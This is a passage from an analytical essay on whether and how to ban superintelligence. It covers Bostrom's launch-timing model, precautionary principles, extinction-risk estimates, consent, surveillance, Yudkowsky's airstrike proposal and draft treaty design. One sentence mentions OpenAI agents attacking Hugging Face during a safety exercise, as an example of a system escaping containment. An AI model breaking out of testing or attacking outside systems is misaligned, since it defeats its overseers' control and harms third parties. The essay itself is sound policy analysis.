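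Jones acknowledges that his models leave out safety research, which could make waiting better. He also acknowledges that they treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, an equivalence many people would reject. Houlden extended the models to include pauses in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). After fixing an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that pausing was the best choice in some cases where the original results had not shown this.

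### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Bostrom (2003) observed that people who care mainly about those now alive should want faster progress, since they must weigh dying of old age against dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom (2026) analyzes that trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comparing humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation.

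He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately gives people more years on average than never launching it if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the risk that it kills everyone. This is true when x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33 per cent.

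These limits compare launching now with a permanent ban. When waiting is also possible, the best choice depends on how quickly safety research lowers the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times when a later year of life counts as much as an earlier one:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 80% |
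|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The waits are longest when safety research makes steady but moderate progress, because waiting achieves nothing if there is no progress, while very fast progress soon completes the work. Discounting future years by 3 per cent a year favours more caution, because the distant centuries people might gain count for less. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and no progress on safety, this discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching.

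The model's assumption about ordinary deaths also shortens the waits considerably. It treats 40 years of remaining life as a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, or 2.5 per cent. The real death rate is only about 0.75 per cent, because most people now alive will die much later. In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after it and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, people should launch when it reaches 19 per cent. Putting the real death rate into the same formula lowers this to about 6 per cent. Starting from a risk of 20 per cent, the wait grows from eight months to about eleven years, or slightly less once we allow for people getting older. That would be long enough for a substantial moratorium, even though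 the calculation ignores future generations.

Bostrom's own advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects the fastest progress on safety once developers have a system they can test but have not yet released widely. He would therefore move quickly to that stage and then pause, usually for months or a few years. The plan's weakness is that a dangerous system might escape during testing. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a safety exercise, and a superintelligence would presumably be harder to contain.

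In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations, whose interests Bostrom had done much to promote. Bostrom left future generations for later work and says that his models do not by themselves support any policy. Häggström also thinks that few people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He argues that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk.

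Consent matters even if Bostrom's calculations are right. A patient may choose a dangerous operation, but a surgeon may not perform it on eight billion people without their consent just because it would raise their average life expectancy. This argument also applies to a ban, though less strongly, since a ban would harm dying people who might prefer to take the risk.

### Precautionary principles

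All these calculations need probabilities. Supporters of a precautionary principle want governments to act against some threats before anyone can estimate the probabilities reliably. The philosopher Hans Jonas defended a demanding version in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that when forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, people should give more weight to the bad one. He thought people may gamble with their own lives, but may never gamble with humanity's existence to gain something better. Such a gamble might be excusable only to prevent the worst evil.

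Under Jonas's rule, nobody could build superintelligence to cure ageing or make people rich if it might cause extinction. His exception might allow someone to build it to stop another threat that was about to destroy humanity. But the rule sets no threshold below which we may ignore a risk, and almost any ambitious technology could conceivably lead to disaster.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a broad precautionary principle forbids every option. If we must avoid anything that could cause serious harm, we cannot build superintelligence, but we cannot ban it either, because a ban could leave us without a vaccine in the next pandemic. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. He does, however, accept special precautions against catastrophes.

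Stephen Gardiner tried to avoid this problem in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting the rule to certain situations. Where it applies, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner's conditions, most of which he took from the philosopher John Rawls, are that:

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- people care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
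- the other options have outcomes that people could not accept;
- the threats are realistic.

AI arguably meets the first condition, and extinction is certainly unacceptable. The condition about gains is much harder to meet. A healthy person with a comfortable income may care little about what superintelligence could add, but someone dying of cancer would care a lot. The ban must also guarantee a tolerable outcome. If humanity might die in a pandemic that AI could have prevented, the worst outcome is extinction with or without the ban, and Gardiner's rule doesn't favour either option.

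In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel argues that people should decide how much evidence of harm is enough to require action, then apply the same standard to the precaution itself. If a credible scientific account of how AI could cause extinction is enough to justify a ban, then an equally credible account of how the ban could cause a comparable catastrophe counts against it. Steel would choose the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. A moratorium that exempted medical AI would pass more easily than a permanent ban on all advanced AI because it would leave fewer other dangers unaddressed, and it would also cost less.

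Another version of the principle treats extinction as an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reply that the benefits of AI may be infinite too, since AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If both sides are infinite, comparing them no longer gives an answer. They would rather governments avoid heavy regulation now and spend almost without limit on the staff, information and legal powers to regulate later. Their advice makes sense if the danger will become clear before it is too late to act, which supporters of a ban doubt.

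### Which probabilities?

In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over the future. The median answer was 5 per cent, but it was 10 per cent when the question covered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Respondents did not all see the same wording, but a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so their answers were probably rough impressions.

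In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a prediction tournament for AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events up to a few years away. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median specialist put it at 3 per cent. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Nobody knows how well the superforecasters' skill carries over to long-term predictions about an event that has never happened.

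Individual estimates differ much more. Yudkowsky considers disaster almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Geoffrey Hinton said in December 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within 30 years. In September 2025, Dario Amodei gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction. Yann LeCun has put the risk below that of an asteroid strike.

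The next table shows the longest delay each estimate could justify if the delay removed the whole risk. The figures for people now alive are based on superintelligence preventing all deaths, which would otherwise continue at today's rate. The figures for future generations are based on a future of a billion years, with and without a risk of 0.08 per cent a year from other dangers.

| Risk of extinction from AI | People now alive | Future generations, with other dangers | Future generations, without other dangers |
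|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 6 months | 5 years | 4 million years |
| 3% (specialists in the tournament) | 4 years | 38 years | 30 million years |
| 5% (surveyed researchers) | 7 years | 64 years | 50 million years |
| 10% (Ord) | 14 years | 130 years | 100 million years |

The disagreement over probabilities changes the answer about 25-fold. Whether we count future generations, and whether other dangers threaten them, changes it by a factor of millions. Even if forecasters agreed on a single probability, most of the argument would remain unsettled. They would also need to estimate how much of the risk a delay would remove, a question the surveys did not include.

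Although these numbers are uncertain, a government that lets development continue is also relying on a judgment about the risk, and it needs some reason to think the risk is small enough. Uncertainty makes it harder to defend a precise limit, such as an eleven-year moratorium, but it doesn't make the risk zero.

### Would humanity survive anyway?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that removing any one danger is less valuable in a more dangerous world. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v × (1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the future is worth only four centuries, because humanity will probably die out fairly soon. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth about 1,000 centuries.

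In this model, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × v/r. When r is 20 per cent, that is worth five years of human existence, whereas *Astronomical Waste* equates it with 10 million years of delay. When r is 0.1 per cent, the same reduction is worth 1,000 years. Campaigners who argue that humanity faces many grave threats therefore weaken their own case for saving it from AI on behalf of distant generations. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lists ignoring this background risk as one of the three.

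Thorstad allows that the future could still be enormously valuable if humanity is passing through a short "time of perils", after which the risk falls and stays low. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.01 per cent afterwards. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, would then be worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasted 20 centuries, the same reduction would be worth three. Thorstad compares this with facing a 20 per cent daily risk of death, where surviving today is worth much more if the danger lasts a weekend than if it lasts a year.

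He doubts that greater wisdom or wealth will end the dangerous period soon enough, but he leaves aside the possibility that AI will. That possibility is crucial to whether AI should be banned. If a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from the other dangers, surviving its arrival would be worth a great deal, which is a strong reason to delay it until it is safe. That protection would also be a strong reason to build it eventually, because a permanent ban would leave humanity facing those dangers.

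Critics also reply that the future can be valuable on average even if Thorstad's pessimistic cases are likely. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to consider survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. Even a 1 per cent chance of such a future is worth 10 million years in expectation, and lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth 100,000 years. In a discussion begun by Mathers's *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued similarly that a huge future population isn't a remote possibility, because some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and no group is clearly opposed.

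These replies are fairly persuasive against the claim that the distant future hardly matters, but they assume that the risk stays extremely low for millions of years, and we have no experience on which to base that assumption. Thorstad's objection has less force for people now alive, because a catastrophe this century would cut their lives short whatever happened afterwards. But it does affect Bostrom's hope of very long lives, because a 20 per cent risk of extinction each century would reduce the 1,400-year life expectancy he uses to about 340 years.

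### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If the future could contain trillions of people, even a tiny chance of saving it seems to outweigh any ordinary good. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström, who wants far more caution about AI than Bostrom does in his new paper, was still extremely uneasy at the thought of politicians taking this claim literally. The claim could seem to justify almost any sacrifice for an almost undetectable benefit, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

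The objection is strong when a campaigner demands a ban over a danger they put at one in a billion, but much weaker when the estimated risk is 5 or 10 per cent. Societies regularly spend a great deal to avoid much smaller risks. Most people ignore probabilities below some cut-off, and although any cut-off is arbitrary, one set at one in a million would barely weaken the case for a ban.

An enthusiast for the technology could also argue from tiny probabilities, claiming that each month of delay carries a minute chance of losing some astronomical benefit for ever. Hoel complained that wonderful and terrible futures are equally easy to imagine. If neither side has evidence for its scenario, multiplying a tiny probability by huge stakes doesn't supply any. The calculation is useful only where people have independent reason to think that a danger is real and that a delay would reduce it.

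### A moratorium or a permanent ban

A permanent ban has to pass a different test from a moratorium, because the benefits it gives up never arrive. Let w be the value of a future without superintelligence, as a share of the value of a future with a safe one. If p is the risk of extinction from building it, then a permanent ban is the better choice when

p > 1 − w

In Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation, w is 40/1,400, or about 3 per cent, so only a risk of extinction above about 97 per cent would justify a ban. In Jones's example with 10 per cent growth and a γ of 2, w is about 95 per cent, so a risk of about 5 per cent would be enough to justify one. The thresholds differ because Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would make lives 35 times as long, while Jones assumes in this example that it would only make people richer.

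The right value of p is also the lowest risk that waiting could achieve, which may be far below today's. Someone who thinks the risk is 30 per cent now but would be 1 per cent after three decades of research has a strong reason to support a moratorium but very little reason to support a permanent ban. To support a permanent ban on these grounds, one must believe that the risk will stay high however long people work on it, or that superintelligence has little to offer. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that some inventions would devastate civilisation by default, would support a permanent ban only if superintelligence remained such an invention.

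Most philosophers who emphasise the long-term future want people to build advanced AI eventually. Maas explains in his Verfassungsblog essay that they hope it will help humanity survive other threats, and that some think AI systems could have moral value of their own. He adds that even they might favour giving it up permanently if making it safe turned out to be astronomically unlikely. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

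Some arguments for a permanent ban don't depend on the risk of extinction. Butler's professor in *Erewhon* would not have accepted life as the machines' contented pet, and Hoel originally called strong AI wrong in itself. Safety research would not resolve these objections, because they concern what superintelligence is or what people would become beside it.

A moratorium can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. When the agreed date arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefits are still uncertain, so people postpone the launch again. He also worries that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a halt, lifting it could set off a sudden jump in AI's abilities that was more dangerous than steady progress would have been.

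The Sanders bill would permanently ban superintelligence, so even if superintelligence became safe, Congress would have to pass another law before any American company could build it.

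## Who may impose a ban, and by what means?

An expected value calculation adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are, so a policy on superintelligence could have the best results overall and still wrong particular people. Companies that build superintelligence would expose billions of people to a risk of death they never accepted. If governments stop the companies, some patients will die of diseases that AI might have cured, some poor people will stay poor for longer, and researchers will lose the freedom to work on questions they care about.

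### Endangering other people

Under most liberal theories, people may risk their own lives, but the state may step in when they endanger others. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the state may restrain people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and he counted a "definite risk" of damage as well as damage itself. But nearly everything people do puts somebody else at slight risk, so if we needed the consent of everyone we might hurt, we couldn't do ordinary things like driving.

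The legal scholar George Fletcher proposed in 1972 that the law should judge a risk by whether it is reciprocal. Drivers endanger each other about equally and all benefit from the roads, so none has much of a complaint. Someone who keeps a tiger puts the neighbours at a risk they don't return. Superintelligence is closer to the tiger, because a handful of companies would endanger people in every country. The law often allows such risks on condition that the owner pays for any damage, but nobody could pay for extinction afterwards, so if the risk is real, the law has to act beforehand.

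The patients' claim is also serious. A government that bans a line of medical progress stops others who were willing to help, which goes beyond failing to help. Most people would say that a man who blocks a lifeguard has harmed the swimmer. Rescuers have limits too, though. An ambulance driver may break the speed limit to reach a patient, but may not drive through a crowd.

Old and young people have different interests in delaying superintelligence. Suppose that it would have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone if companies launched it today and a 2 per cent chance if they launched it in ten years, and that it would give survivors much longer lives. A ten-year-old will almost certainly live another decade, so waiting raises her chance of getting the longer life from 90 to about 98 per cent. An 85-year-old has perhaps a one in five chance of living that long, so waiting cuts his chance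 from 90 to about 20 per cent.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that we should compare individuals' complaints rather than add them up. On these numbers, the old man has the stronger complaint. But if AI would add only three years to his life, launching now would gain him about two years on average, while the extra risk would take nearly six from the child. The patients' claim therefore depends heavily on how much superintelligence would improve medicine, and how soon.

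Countries that impose a ban could meet part of that claim with money. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety may owe compensation to those the prohibition disadvantages. If we stop someone with epilepsy from driving, for example, we should help with their taxi fares. Countries that banned superintelligence could likewise spend more on ordinary medical research and on the incomes of the poorest, though this would not help a patient whose disease only a superintelligence could have cured.

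### Freedom of research

Freedom of research protects reading, arguing and publishing much more than experiments. Doctors may not test a drug on people who haven't consented, however much they might learn. If training a superintelligence would endanger everyone, forbidding it would be consistent with that rule.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty goes further. It would have officials interview researchers and track their jobs, and it would forbid governments to fund, host or publish prohibited research, or to help anyone teach it. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

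Mill thought newspapers should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a dealer's house, where the words would lead more directly to harm. A paper on cheaper training falls between these cases, since its readers would need time and a lot of chips to do anything dangerous with it. The drafters would restrict it anyway, because steady improvements, a sudden breakthrough or a new approach to AI could make their limits on computing useless. That is a reasonable argument for restricting a few results, but a weaker one for tracking people from job to job.

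A gentler precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to pay former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Paying AI researchers to change fields would compensate them and make them less tempted to continue their work in secret.

### Do polls show consent?

Roussel and colleagues cite a poll finding that 64 per cent of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, conducted the poll, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. About 60 per cent also backed the institute's earlier call for a six-month pause.

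These figures measure support, which is different from consent. Other patients on a ward can't consent to a patient's operation for her. Similarly, 64 per cent of Americans can't consent for the rest, or for the 96 per cent of humanity who live elsewhere. People who agree that superintelligence should wait until it is safe also haven't necessarily agreed to interviews with foreign inspectors or to a war.

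The polls are more useful against the developers, who can hardly say that the public has quietly accepted the risk. But we can't require everyone's consent either. If each person had a veto, one objector could stop superintelligence, and one dying patient hoping for a cure could stop the ban. Democracies deal with this by letting elected legislatures decide, within limits that protect individual rights, and by letting voters change their minds later. An act of Parliament therefore has an authority that a poll lacks, though only within Britain.

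### Bostrom's urn

Some inventions might be so dangerous that ordinary legislation could not contain them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't un-invent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided drawing a black ball mainly through luck.

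Nick Bostrom's main example in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in 1933 and persuades President Roosevelt to close every physics department. Some of the dismissed physicists guess the secret, and scientists abroad discover it independently. After a few cities are destroyed, governments confiscate glass and raid homes.

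The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is the world's present condition, in which states can't reliably stop every individual from committing a crime, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but doesn't claim that it is true.

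He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | Example | Who causes the disaster | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear bombs anyone can make | A few people who want destruction | Intensive policing |
| 2a | Nuclear arsenals that a surprise attack could wipe out | Powerful states afraid of each other | Global governance |
| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Millions of people who each do slight damage | Regulation that every state enforces |
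| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Well-meaning people who misjudge the risk | More caution, if everyone shares it |

The policing is meant to address Type 1. Threats of punishment don't deter someone who is willing to die, and if one person in a million is like that, there are about 8,000 such people worldwide. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious activity. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output.

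Superintelligence does not obviously call for surveillance of everyone. In a note, Bostrom classes a race to build it as Type 2a, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. A few companies and governments would cause that disaster, so inspectors would need to watch data centres but could leave everyone else alone. If training became cheap enough for a small group with ordinary computers, however, superintelligence would become a Type 1 problem. The falling cost of training therefore threatens liberty as well as safety. An early ban might spare people much worse surveillance later if it slowed that fall, but would otherwise have to become more intrusive every year.

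### The danger of permanent tyranny

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance thorough enough to stop every bomb-maker could also protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control how everyone lives. A world government captured by an extreme ideology might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian governments have had to compete with freer and richer countries, whose example weakened them, and that a world government would have no such neighbours.

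Bostrom argues that waiting until a black ball appears could leave too little time, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly unused. He concedes that this creates what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", a ready-made system of control that someone would only have to switch on, and offers several answers. Engineers could design the system so that several independent bodies had to approve each use. A careful project in calm times might forestall a worse one in a crisis. Even if the project did make tyranny more likely, the protection might be worth it. He gives no overall verdict and leaves most of the arguments against surveillance to others.

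These answers are not very reassuring. Independent bodies are a safeguard only while they stay independent, and the surveillance would help a government take them over. States have also built the largest weapons programmes, including the Soviet Union's secret biological one, so giving them more power over individuals would not restrain some of the most dangerous actors. And Bostrom's threshold for devastation includes disasters from which humanity would recover, whereas a worldwide tyranny might last indefinitely. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that the urn contains a black ball and still argues that Bostrom's recommendation would not help.

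Secrecy would make abuse harder to notice. Howard Morland, who wrote the 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb that the American government tried to suppress, argued that letting a few experts put subjects off limits protected the nuclear establishment from criticism. Bostrom mentions this concern as one reason somebody might leak a dangerous secret. Officials enforcing a ban on AI research would also have trouble proving that they were hiding only what they had to.

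### Striking data centres

Yudkowsky argued for enforcing a ban by force if necessary in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for *Time* in March 2023. He wanted governments to agree to shut down all large computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone may use to train AI, and lower the cap over time, with no exception for militaries. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built such a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

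All laws ultimately rest on force, and a ban that nobody would enforce against a determined violator would bind only the cautious. But a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the proposal in Yudkowsky's essay went well beyond a treaty with strong penalties, because it meant attacking countries that had never signed. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* complained that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the nuclear war his plan might start.

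Whether his ranking makes sense depends on the probabilities. Suppose that bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country carries a 5 per cent risk of a war that kills five billion people, an expected loss of 250 million lives. If the data centre had a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, destroying it would save, in expectation, at most 82 million of the people now alive. The chance of extinction would have to be above 3 per cent for the strike to save more lives than it took. Yudkowsky thinks it is far higher, but the government ordering the strike would have to be right about that and about what was in the data centre.

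Governments have been wrong about whether a country had banned weapons. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction and found no stockpiles. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later concluded that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret and more determined weapons programme. When Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it. So strikes can work against a weak country with a single site. They have worked less well in Iran, which lost centrifuges and buildings but kept its uranium and shut inspectors out.

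Data centres are less dangerous to bomb than reactors because they release no radiation. But they may also handle hospital records and bank payments, and a copy of the model may exist elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues try to limit the use of force. Under their draft, a member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb the project, but would first have to try sanctions and diplomacy if there was time. The attack would have to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker would have to say publicly what would end the attack, and could not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

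The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which applies if "an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Osirak, which Israel had called self-defence. The draft's check on abuse is also weak. An executive council would review each attack afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

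### Less drastic designs

When a law limits people's rights, courts in many countries ask whether a milder measure would have achieved the same end (necessity) and whether the law does too much harm for what it achieves (proportionality). When a technology's dangers are uncertain, it also matters whether a government could reverse the decision if it turned out to be wrong.

In his book-length essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes banning only AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* calls everything else "Tool AI". An example is AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person but does nothing else. Systems with two of the three properties would need much more care. Developers of autonomous systems would have to give a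 numerical probability of failure and justify it, as engineers do in other dangerous industries.

Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little, since doctors and chemists could still use powerful specialised tools. He admits that slower progress on cures would be "a real cost". But he argues that waiting is the safer mistake, because humanity could still build superintelligence later, to almost everyone's benefit, while a fatal launch could not be undone. This is a strong argument about humanity as a whole, but it is less persuasive for the roughly 620 million people who would die during a ten-year wait at today's death rate.

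Aguirre's ban is also broader now than when he proposed it. AI agents now work for long periods on many kinds of task, so a strict reading of his three properties might cover products that people already use. He would restrict even Tool AI, with strong limits on which models companies may release to the public, because users can strip out the safeguards.

A moratorium with exit conditions gives up the same benefits while it lasts, but it requires governments to say what would end it. How they word those conditions affects whether the restriction stays proportionate. Scher and colleagues propose a moratorium and suggest that leaders might also wait for solutions to unemployment and concentrated power before lifting it. Those are real problems, but preventing unemployment would not justify bombing a data centre. If governments justify exceptional powers by the danger of extinction, they should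 give up those powers once that danger has passed and use ordinary laws to address the other problems.

Winter and Bullock would ban nothing for now but would prepare governments to act later, an approach they call "radical optionality". They want companies to report on their most advanced models, independent auditors to check the reports, and the law to protect employees who warn officials of a danger. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They would also create a reserve corps of experts the government could call on in an emergency.

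These measures are cheap and easy to repeal, and people on both sides could support most of them. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers because they worry that a government would use them against its opponents. They point to the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the department punished the company over a contract by misusing powers meant for wartime and for foreign adversaries. Without wider powers, though, a government could learn that a training run was dangerous and have no legal way to stop it. Another of their suggestions might fill this gap. A legislature could pass a rule now that takes effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model failing a particular safety test. The rule would work only if the danger showed up in the test before it appeared elsewhere.

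A full ban today fails the test of necessity if there will be clear warning of the danger, because preparation would be enough. Without that warning, a government that only prepares may act too late, even if it is well informed. Aguirre's ban falls between a full ban and preparation alone, and it would be less intrusive if officials could enforce it by monitoring only the largest data centres.

### Who would lift the ban?

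Unlike the 2025 Statement, the draft treaty specifies who could lift the restrictions. Its executive council could do so only if the American and Chinese governments agreed, so either government could keep the halt in place for ever. Together they could end it over the objections of every other member, although they govern only about a fifth of humanity. Other countries could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. A country that left would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The remaining members could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

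A panel of scientists would have different problems. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that would profit from ending a ban, and others work for groups that campaigned for the ban. The panel would also lack some of the best evidence, because nobody could test a safety method on a superintelligence without building one, which the ban would forbid. Its members would have to extrapolate from weaker systems, and they might reasonably disagree.

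Even if a panel of scientists unanimously estimated that a system had a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, they would have no special authority to say whether that risk was acceptable. The 85-year-old and the ten-year-old might disagree about that without either making a scientific mistake. The phrase "demonstrably safe" obscures this choice because it doesn't specify how small the remaining risk must be. A law could separate the two decisions by having an independent body publish the estimate and elected legislatures set the limit. That would work within a democracy, but there is no elected legislature to set the limit for a worldwide ban, and China's citizens could not vote out the officials who decided for them.

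The law must also say what happens if the judges can't agree. Under the draft treaty, deadlock keeps the ban in force. Under a law with an expiry date, deadlock ends the ban, as when the American ban on some semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress had not renewed it. An expiry date protects people against a ban that outlives its reasons, but a failure to agree could then restart the race. Whether people want deadlock to continue the ban will depend on whether they fear extinction more than permanent control by a few governments.
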